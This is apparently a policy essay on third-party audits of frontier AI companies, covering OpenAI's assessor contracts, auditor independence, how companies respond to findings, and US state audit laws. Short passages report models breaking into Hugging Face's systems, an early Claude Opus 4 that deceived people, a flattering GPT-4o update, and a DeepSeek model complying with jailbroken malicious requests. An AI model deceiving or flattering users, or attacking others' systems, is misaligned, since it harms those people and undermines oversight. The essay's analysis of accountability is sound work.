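OpenAI's terms on publication have improved in some ways since 2025, when the company published excerpts from its contracts with the outsiders who tested its models before release. This table compares those excerpts with the terms Transluce disclosed in November 2026.

| | Contracts quoted in 2025 | Transluce's agreement in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | OpenAI offered it to every assessor, and some declined | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
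| Control over the report | OpenAI had to approve any publication in writing | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information |
| Results on unreleased models | Confidential unless OpenAI agreed | Transluce cannot publish them |
| The terms of the agreement | Confidential | Transluce can describe them |

If a company can contractually veto an auditor's reports, readers have little reason to trust the ones that appear, since they can't know how many others the company stopped. OpenAI did approve several critical or technical reports under the old terms, and said that it was checking for accuracy and confidentiality. The new arrangement is still clearly better, because Transluce can publish unfavourable findings and say whether redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce will also report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The full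 report, without redactions, goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally is a serious weakness. The models that attacked Hugging Face were internal, and the White House accord's promise to keep models from breaking into other people's systems matters most for models like these. If Transluce found another such danger in an unreleased model, it could tell the committee but not the public. OpenAI reasonably wants to hide its next product's abilities from competitors, but it could still do that while letting Transluce publish findings without technical details, or after the model's release.

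Apollo negotiated slightly different rules. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects what readers can judge. It can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This may prevent the assessors from reporting rumours as fact. In a compliance review, though, the company would decide whether to confirm an employee's remark that a release was missing from the files. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

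Payment seems to be the least troubling part of these agreements. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for the pilot. But it hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, and the two have not settled the details. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can reject someone over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, though "confidentiality" could easily become an excuse to keep out someone who tends to speak up. Refusing a fee therefore removes only part of OpenAI's influence, and perhaps not the larger part if the supplier experiment's finding about selection is correct.

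### Complaints about access

Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Outside researchers were more critical in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees at all. None of them could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

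A company-approved list of employees to interview would worry any financial auditor. Managers would probably leave off the employees who most need to talk to an outsider, and few people will report a problem if they know the company will hear about the conversation. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October had warned that the company might retreat from its promise to outside auditors. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, said the company was giving assessors access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

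Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were publicly disputing the scope of the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to send six people for four months to investigate training, testing and internal use. OpenAI's Mark Chen called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Chen was also disappointed at an "attempt to influence decision making" while the two sides were still talking.

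Nobody outside the talks can tell who is right about the original offer. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, concluding that the access was too limited to assess the claims Apollo had agreed to assess, but this is not really a separate opinion from that of Nightingale's founder, Von Arx. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its own standards for a credible assessment. Six weeks before the pilot began, Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such programmes might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence.

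Apollo complained in public about OpenAI, whose cooperation it needs. An independent auditor should do that, so the dispute is mildly encouraging about the assessors. But the arrangement is discouraging, because the scope was still open to negotiation after OpenAI had announced the programme, and Apollo's only real means of pressure was publicity. A less well-known evaluator, or one that depended on OpenAI's fees, might have accepted the smaller job and kept quiet.

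### What Anthropic has done since its pledge

Anthropic has kept more of its promise so far. METR has continuing access, and its report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field despite the redactions. But Anthropic still chooses its assessor, and one report is not enough to show whether METR will stay critical after a year inside the company.

Anthropic's other main partner, Accenture, raises more obvious doubts about independence. Kalkar and colleagues describe the partnership as the start of a full-service evaluation practice, which could bring thousands of experienced auditors into a field that has very few. But Accenture sells services that depend on Anthropic's models. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asked that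 evaluators have no other significant business with the AI company, and Accenture would struggle to meet that condition if it assessed Anthropic.

Accenture's size may help it resist pressure over an audit fee, because a firm with large revenues from elsewhere can better afford to lose one client than a small non-profit can. Size doesn't help if the firm earns more from consulting for the client than from auditing it, as Arthur Andersen did at Enron. Accenture could reduce the conflict by assessing only Anthropic's competitors, but they would have to show their secrets to a rival's partner.

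### Remedies and what they cost

A written right to publish is the substantial remedy that is easiest to adopt. Charnock and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, recommend that embedded evaluators publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company would see each report first and could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any redaction affected the conclusions. If the company refused them access to something, it would have to explain why.

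These terms reduce the company's control over its secrets and its reputation. Lawyers may also worry that a candid report could hurt the company in court. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage much of this by agreeing on rules for publication, redaction and legal demands before the work starts. With a standard contract, evaluators would not each have to negotiate alone, and it would be obvious when one company insisted on unusual restrictions. The main drawback is that, as long as the arrangement is voluntary, a company that dislikes the terms can refuse to let anyone in.

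Another safeguard is disclosure of conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's announcement includes rules on this and on cooling-off periods. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Disclosure lets readers allow for an assessor's interests, but they may not know by how much. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which advisers who disclosed a conflict gave more biased advice than those who didn't, and the people they advised did not discount it enough. Publishing an auditor's conflicts is useful mainly if someone has the power to disqualify the auditor because of them.

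Rotation limits how familiar auditors become with the company they audit. US rules make the partner in charge of a listed company's audit step aside after five years, although the firm can stay. Five years is a long time in AI, so an embedded assessor might need to leave after one. But each new assessor has to learn how the company works, and the company has to vet another outsider. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, because AI systems change too quickly for an annual visit. An assessment organisation could work continuously and still rotate its staff by replacing one or two people every few months. Replacing the whole organisation would be harder, because few evaluators have the right skills and some of them already work for several of the leading developers.

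A company could also let its independent directors, rather than its managers, choose the auditor. Listed companies in the US already do this with their financial auditors. The White House accord requires a committee of independent directors anyway, so the change would add almost no work. It would help when managers want a lenient report and directors want an accurate one, but it would do little when both want to release a profitable model on time. The auditor would also still depend on the company for the job.

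Assignment by a regulator would break that link, and it has the best experimental support. A public body could keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each company, at random or by expertise, as Stein and colleagues suggested. However, a government could use the list to favour friendly firms or exclude critics. A random draw might also send a specialist in biological weapons to examine a company's cybersecurity. Many firms in Gujarat could measure a chimney's emissions, but only a handful can currently examine a frontier AI developer, and the draw would have to exclude any with a conflict of interest.

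With pooled funding, companies would no longer pay their auditors directly. Kalkar and colleagues, who are evaluators themselves and so have a stake in how evaluators are paid, want companies to pay into a fund, from which an intermediary would select and pay qualified organisations. This would separate those who pay for evaluations from those who carry them out, without making taxpayers pay. The cost need not be a burden. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an audit with a moderate level of assurance would cost $1 million or more. For a developer that earns $500 million a year, $1 million would be 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest developers it would be a far smaller share.

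The harder problem is control of the fund. If the largest contributors sit on its board, together they can still choose and pay their own auditors. If contributions are voluntary, a company can stop paying after a bad report. A small developer may also object to sharing the cost of audits that its bigger rivals make necessary. A board without industry members and a fixed levy would solve the first two problems, but companies are unlikely to set up such a fund unless a government makes them.

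If the supplier experiment is a good guide, assigning auditors to companies is more urgent than setting up a fund to pay them. The six companies that signed the accord could try this without a new law. They could ask a body that none of them controls to draw up a list of qualified auditors, accept whichever one it assigned to them, and keep paying the fees themselves.

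## Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An independent auditor who finds a serious fault usually can't make the company fix it. The company may fix it, dispute it or ignore it, and outsiders often can't tell which. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tallied how companies had responded to outside findings. They found no public record of an adequate response to 86% of the findings they considered significant risks.

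### 1,120 findings and 25 recorded responses

The researchers collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in several steps.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
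| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Findings with a specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 25 |

A finding counted as adverse only if it rested on evidence and pointed to a credible safety hazard, as defined in the companies' own safety frameworks. A report that a model had failed every hacking task would not qualify. A response had to be a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly documented and credited to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count.

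Two findings from 2025 by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation illustrate the definition. Its staff found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could have taken control of that computer and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day and publicly credited the centre, so its response appears to meet every part of the definition.

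The centre also tested a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek doesn't appear to have announced a fix. It may have distrusted a report by a rival country's government. It had also already published the model's weights, so it could not have fixed the copies that people had downloaded.

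Governments rarely stepped in when companies did not respond. The Belfer Center researchers documented policymakers taking up 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) in some way, but only one case involved binding action.

### What a missing response can mean

The 86% of findings without a recorded response may include faults that companies fixed. A company may fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting whoever found the fault. Nobody outside the companies knows how many faults they fixed this way. If they had fixed half of these 154 findings, the true share with a fix would be 57% instead of 14%.

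A company may also have a good reason to reject a finding. OpenAI points out that a model's performance depends partly on the tools and software an evaluator connects to it, so a fault may come from the evaluator's set-up. Under the study's definition, a detailed public rebuttal would not count as a response, because it is not a safety measure. Some reports came out only in summer 2026, which left companies little time to respond.

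Published reports also leave out some of what outsiders find. When a hired evaluator privately reports a fault and the company fixes it before release, there may be no public record of it, which would make companies look less responsive than they are. But confidentiality agreements can also hide warnings that companies ignored, which would have the opposite effect. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

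The study's biggest limitation for accountability commitments is that most of the reports were model evaluations, not compliance reviews. It can't show whether a company would do more or less in response to proof that it skipped a promised test than in response to a bad test result. The company might do more because the breach is embarrassing and hard to dispute, or less because it can no longer run the test before the release.

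It does show that the public usually can't tell whether a company has fixed a fault. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that companies respond consistently. Some observers doubt that even the companies' own tests have much influence. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* predicts that the results won't affect safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If that is right, a better auditor would not solve the problem, because companies already have evidence that they don't use.

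### What auditors lacked in 2021

Auditors had complained about inaction long before frontier companies invited them in. In the 2021 survey reported in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 80% of auditors said they had recommended changes to AI systems that the companies did not make. An auditor who had seen just one recommendation refused could belong to the 80%, so companies may have rejected a much smaller share of recommendations. The figure is therefore not comparable with the Belfer Center's 86%, which is a share of findings. Some refusals were also probably sensible.

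The survey's list of what auditors needed but lacked is more informative. Forty-three auditors answered, including some who worked inside the companies they audited.

| What auditors needed but lacked | Share of 43 auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time | 65% |
| The power to require specific changes before a system's release | 53% |
| The power to require changes to engineering practices | 51% |
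| Reports of harm after release | 42% |
| The ability to publish an audit report | 37% |
| Technical inputs to the system | 35% |
| Access to the people who built or deployed it | 23% |

More auditors lacked a promise to fix problems than lacked any kind of access. Much of the 2026 debate about embedded assessors has been about access, such as whether they can read Slack messages or talk freely to staff. These auditors' experience suggests that a company could open all its files and still leave the main problem unsolved, which is the lack of a commitment to fix what auditors find. The sample is small, though, and most of these auditors examined systems much simpler than a frontier model.

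The power to change engineering practices matters especially for compliance. If a company skipped a test because nobody was responsible for scheduling it, running the test late doesn't keep it from being skipped again at the next release. An auditor would want the company to find out why it missed the test and whether it had missed others.

Cathy O'Neil, whose firm audited HireVue's hiring software, told the researchers that audits would happen only if companies faced pressure from regulators, lawsuits or damage to their reputation. She added, "And right now, we only have reputational risk. Sometimes." HireVue did stop analysing applicants' faces, but Birhane and colleagues note that it announced such changes only after a privacy group complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint probably influenced that decision more than O'Neil's audit did.

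### Products that changed

Outside findings sometimes lead to large improvements. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of face-analysis programs, named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Face++. By the time Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the programs for *Actionable Auditing* (2019), all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points lower. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women.

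Amazon later released an update too, after the second audit named it. *Saving Face* (2020) reports a further test, in which the gap in accuracy between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.50 for Amazon and 19.10 for Clarifai, a smaller company. Clarifai could have read the earlier audits and fixed the same fault, but it seems to have had less reason to act because nobody had named it. Microsoft and Amazon also did best at guessing a person's gender, the task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. The researchers suspect that public audits push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. Similarly, an AI company caught skipping one safety test might become much more careful about that test but not about its other promises.

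Twitter responded more fully when users noticed bias in its photo-cropping algorithm. The company acknowledged the problem and, as Verma and colleagues recount, stopped using the algorithm for most image previews. It also published the code and offered prizes to people who found further faults. Twitter probably gave up little by removing the cropping, since it could show the whole picture instead.

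Developers of frontier models have also changed releases after warnings. In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic said it had largely corrected the cause before release. But its own staff had seen similar behaviour, so it is unclear how much Apollo's warning contributed to the fix.

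A month earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that it flattered them excessively. Some of OpenAI's own testers had warned before the release that something felt off, but the company went ahead because other results looked good.

These examples come from people who looked for successes, so they can't show how often companies act on outside findings, but they do suggest when companies are likely to. Most of the companies faced public criticism, and the repairs were usually minor compared with the embarrassment. ChatGPT Agent's flaws also put OpenAI's own customers at risk. None of these cases involved a finding that required a company to postpone its most profitable model, which would be a much harder test.

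### A settlement that required a fix

Discriminatory housing adverts kept appearing on Facebook despite years of criticism and several promises to fix them. Journalists' investigations helped to prompt legal action, and in 2022 the US Justice Department reached a settlement with Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta agreed to stop using an audience-selection tool for housing adverts and to build a system that reduced differences in which groups saw them. The settlement set targets and deadlines, and an outside firm, Guidehouse, checked whether Meta met them. A court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

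The fine was about $115,000, which was the legal maximum but trivial for Meta. The enforceable deadlines and outside checks probably mattered more, because Meta could no longer answer each new audit with another promise. Guidehouse also had a narrower and clearer job than most AI auditors, since it only had to decide whether Meta was meeting agreed targets, not whether its advertising was fair.

### Where to send a finding

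Outsiders without a contract often have trouble getting a finding to someone who can act on it. In July 2023, many leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report faults. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, the companies were keeping this promise unevenly more than a year later. Some companies paid researchers who found security flaws, but few strongly encouraged research on safety, and the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of it. Researchers who tested whether a chatbot would help with an attack could lose their accounts.

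Outsiders who find a fault may also not know whom to tell, and a company can't respond to a finding that never reaches the right team. Many businesses build products on the same model, so a single fault may affect the developer and hundreds of its customers. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* described a reporting process as ad hoc as writing a paper and posting it online.

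*FLARE-AI* (2026) points out that researchers with no contract can react quickly when new problems emerge. A public reporting channel would help them, provided that someone is required to reply. *Who Audits the Auditors?* quotes an internal audit lead at a social media company who said that the company already had a system for reporting harm, and that having one "doesn't automatically solve the problem".

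### What happens when a medicine factory fails an inspection

The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, inspects American medicine factories and can fault a manufacturer for not following its own written procedures. A compliance review of an AI company's safety framework similarly checks whether the company follows rules it wrote itself.

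| Step | Medicine factory | AI company under the White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Inspectors give managers a written list of problems at the end of the visit | An external auditor assesses the company's controls, in a form the accord does not specify |
| Deadline | The company has 15 working days to answer a warning letter | None |
| Remedy | The company must explain how it will correct each violation and prevent a repeat, and by when | The company decides |
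| Re-inspection | The FDA verifies the corrections before it closes the case, usually by returning to the factory | An internal team checks that someone fixes problems, but no outsider has to |
| Penalty | The FDA can block imports or hold up approval of new drugs, and courts can order seizures or punish the company | None |

A manufacturer can dispute the FDA's list of problems, which is not a final verdict. If the FDA is not satisfied, it may send a warning letter, which it normally publishes. Customers and competitors can then read about the problem, and the company cannot close the case just by promising to do better.

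These powers don't guarantee a quick result. The FDA warned the Indian manufacturer Ranbaxy about one of its factories in 2006 and blocked imports of some 30 of its drugs in 2008. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary didn't plead guilty to selling substandard drugs until 2013, when the company agreed to pay $500 million. AI developers release several models in the time one such case takes, so they would need shorter deadlines. Many AI safeguards also have no test comparable to sampling a batch of tablets and checking it against a chemical standard.

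Aviation has a milder arrangement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents and recommends changes, but cannot order anyone to make them. The Department of Transportation must by law reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation addressed to it, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation and, if not, why. The board publishes the reply and keeps a public record of whether it considers the response acceptable.

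The board says that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations over the decades. That figure can't be fairly compared with the 25 responses to 179 findings, because the board's recipients include public bodies and have had much longer to act, and an air crash creates pressure that a laboratory test does not. Still, the board's record suggests that an investigator without enforcement powers can have considerable influence if recipients have to respond publicly.

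### What an auditor needs besides access

Before the work starts, an auditor needs to know who at the company must respond to the findings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises some safety frameworks for not making clear who has the authority to decide. The independent board committee that the accord requires would be a reasonable choice, because it can overrule the managers responsible for a launch. It could promise to answer every serious finding in writing within, say, 15 working days, either accepting the finding and setting a date for the fix or explaining why the company disagrees. This would make valid findings harder to ignore and still let the company contest a bad test.

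Auditors also need the right to return and check whether the fix worked. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) observe that most companies publish test results from either before or after they add safeguards, but not both. Results from before the safeguards were added don't show whether they work. If a company publishes only the later results, readers can't tell whether the safeguards stopped the model or whether it was never capable of the dangerous task. An auditor should therefore repeat the original test on the repaired system and, if the company broke a promise, also examine the next few releases.

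Charnock and colleagues want outsiders to be able to scrutinize both the assessor's findings and the developer's response. A simple public log could list each serious finding, the date of the report, and whether the company had fixed it, disputed it or not replied. The company could delay publishing details that would help an attacker. The log would let researchers see whether a company had ignored a finding or fixed it without saying so. Having to guess this is the main weakness of the Belfer Center's figures.

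A log won't be enough if the company gains more from breaking a promise than it loses from getting caught, as in the earlier example of the $10 million breach. Someone then has to impose a penalty. A corporate customer could make payment conditional on fixing serious findings, an insurer could raise its premium, or the board could agree in advance to delay the next release until an auditor has confirmed the fix. A legal penalty would be harder for the company to negotiate away.

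The written answers and the log don't require a law. OpenAI already lets Transluce report what access the company refused. Their next agreement could also let Transluce publish, 90 days after each report, a list of the findings that OpenAI had not answered.

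## Whether audits should be required by law and auditors licensed

A log of unanswered findings can exist only where a company has let an auditor in. Under the White House accord, a company can drop an auditor it dislikes, and a company that never signed doesn't have to hire one. Lawmakers can accept this, make audits compulsory, or keep them voluntary and offer a legal advantage to companies that are audited. American states tried versions of all three in 2026. The longest-running test of a compulsory AI audit is New York City's law on hiring software, which has gone badly, though several of its faults were avoidable.

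### The argument for each approach

The best argument for voluntary audits is that nobody yet knows how to do some of them well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If a legislature writes a test into law, auditors may have to keep using it for years after they have found a better one. This is less of a problem for compliance reviews.

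Nearly all the respondents to the 2021 survey of people involved in auditing supported compulsory audits. Supporters can reply that voluntary audits mostly cover companies that expect to do well, and that a legal requirement would cover the others too.

Connecticut is trying the third approach. Under a law passed in May 2026, the state can approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) for a pilot programme. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that get their systems verified can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. An early version of a California bill, SB 813, might have gone further. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes a certificate that could have protected developers from liability in lawsuits over certified models.

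A certificate that helps a company in court would give the lawyers who have blocked audits a reason to want one. But it would also give the company more reason to pick a lenient auditor, and it might make it harder for people harmed by a certified product to win their cases. Companies that expect to fail would still avoid audits.

### What New York requires

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit for race and sex bias in software that helps decide hiring or promotions. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that software will assess them. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

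Under this law, software doesn't have to pass its audit, so an employer that publishes the figures can keep using software that strongly favours men. Federal discrimination law still applies, but the city relied on embarrassment and job seekers' choices to push employers towards fairer software.

To calculate the bias ratio, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the software advances 100 men and 90 women. The rates are 50% and 45%, so the women's ratio is 45/50, or 0.9. If the software gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. A ratio below 0.8 breaks the four-fifths rule of thumb that pymetrics used.

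Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their sex. The auditor has to report their number but leaves them out of the ratio, so the published figure is still 0.9 whatever the software did with them. Suppose also that all 50 were women. If the software rejected them, it advanced only 90 of 250 women, or 36%, and the true ratio is 0.72. If it advanced them, it advanced 56% of women and 50% of men, and so favoured women.

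Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for real audits in *Auditing the Audits*. They collected all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to November 2024, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where the audit disclosed how many applicants had missing data, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, in which all those applicants belonged to one group. That is unlikely. When the researchers assumed instead that those applicants resembled the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document meant to reassure job seekers.

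### The search for audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so other parts of the job market may differ. Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500.

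These numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers software only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment, meaning the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human decisions. Two employers can therefore use the same program and only one needs an audit. Each employer decides whether the law covers its use, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

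Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is exempt or doesn't use such software. This is worse than a low compliance rate, because nobody can calculate the rate.

Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told researchers that many of the hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that line, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Those clients may have decided that posting the audit was a bigger financial risk than being fined. The city could fine an employer at most about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a plaintiff win much more than that in a discrimination case.

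Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using the software instead, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. It is hard to say whether applicants gained, since human recruiters can be biased too and no law requires employers to audit them.

### What people in the New York audit business think of the law

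For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners between July and December 2023, including auditors, lawyers, and consultants who prepared companies for audits. Many sold services that the law had created a demand for, which makes their criticism of it more credible.

Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but did not think it worked well. One compared it to a first pancake, which is always "pretty awful" but necessary for the later ones. Interviewees complained that the law's definition of covered software left huge loopholes, and those who knew how the law was drafted blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers.

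Auditors also had trouble getting data. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor that built the software often holds the information. One auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get it, and confidentiality agreements hindered others. The city's guidance on choosing data was so loose that, according to the same auditor, someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another auditor described a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women because half the population is.

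The law did some good inside companies. One auditor said it got clients thinking about responsible AI and left them with a single document describing their system. Another told clients that the law was a golden opportunity to change things. These benefits are modest and depend on the employer deciding that the law applies to it.

### How the city enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% never reached the department.

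The department had also checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

Enforcement may now get tougher. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It has named algorithmic decision-making as one of its interests. DLA Piper and WilmerHale are law firms that sell compliance advice to employers, so they have some reason to emphasise the risk, but the department does have more staff.

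New York's experience is good evidence against a mandate in which companies decide whether they are covered, nobody collects the audits and the regulator waits for complaints. It is much weaker evidence against mandates in general, because without the law there would probably have been even fewer published audits.

### Illinois makes frontier audits compulsory

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, largely copies laws in California and New York State that require developers to publish safety information. The Illinois law also requires developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

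As summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the act requires large developers to create, publish and implement a safety framework covering catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, internal governance and the company's own use of its models. An audit of compliance with the act should therefore check whether the company followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues proposed the same compliance review in 2025, but under the act the company can't refuse it.

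Illinois avoided two of New York's mistakes. New York let employers decide for themselves whether they were covered. The Illinois test is mostly numerical. A developer must meet the $500 million revenue threshold and have a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the count includes later modifications as well as the original training run. Only a few companies are anywhere near these figures. New York also put the duty on the customer, whereas an Illinois auditor will deal directly with the company that built the model and has the records.

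But the developer still picks its auditor, and the factory and supplier experiments suggest that this is a serious weakness. Making the audit compulsory doesn't remove the weakness and could make it worse, because a company that never wanted an audit has more reason to look for an easy one. The act requires auditors to be "competent" and financially independent of frontier companies, but according to Kalkar and colleagues it doesn't name a body to decide who qualifies.

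### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California and Virginia do not require audits. They are first trying to build, or at least considering building, a supply of trustworthy auditors. This table compares their new laws with Illinois's.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
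| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the act, including its rules on safety frameworks | To be settled as the state develops standards | Not specified | Not applicable |
| Who may audit | "Competent" auditors who are financially independent | The state designates IVOs that show expertise, independence and documented methods | Registered auditors only | The state is studying whether to license IVOs |
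| What it produces | An annual audit, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication of results | A group of state-designated IVOs | A state register of auditors | Advice to the legislature |
| When it starts | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | IVOs need designation by 2028 | Auditors must register by 2029 | A licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (2026), an Office of Senate Floor Analyses report on an earlier version, names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom has also published polling in which 67% of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs, but the figure warrants some caution because Fathom commissioned the polling.

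The companion law, AB 1405, is stricter about auditors. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes it as banning unregistered people or companies from offering or conducting AI audits. The group campaigns for AI legislation and testified on the California bills, so it is well informed about them but not neutral.

The first compulsory audits in Illinois are due in 2028, a year before California's deadline for auditors to register, and Illinois has no register of its own. Developers could use an IVO designated by California, and cautious developers probably would, because it would help show that their auditor was competent.

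### Bills in Congress that could override the states

Two federal proposals from summer 2026 would give licensed auditors a central role in AI regulation. Neither had become law by October, when Kalkar and colleagues compared them.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft released in June, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, which would audit frontier models for catastrophic risk twice a year. It would also override some state AI laws. If these included Illinois's audit requirement, a federal audit could replace the state one before the first state audit happened. Supporters of audits might welcome the change, because federal audits would be twice as frequent and the auditors would need a licence. They might be less happy that the draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits, including for negligence, unless they committed wilful misconduct.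 Brundage and colleagues want governments to punish negligent audits.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to be assessed every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department. Kalkar and colleagues do not list an override of state law among the act's main provisions.

Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress. As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. It would not act against a company that had skipped a promised test if the company's model turned out to be harmless. Such a law might help in an emergency but would do little to enforce accountability commitments.

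Not all large developers want Congress to replace the states as regulators. Matching state laws are almost as convenient for a developer as a single federal law, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the nearly identical laws in California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

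### Does a mandate need qualified auditors?

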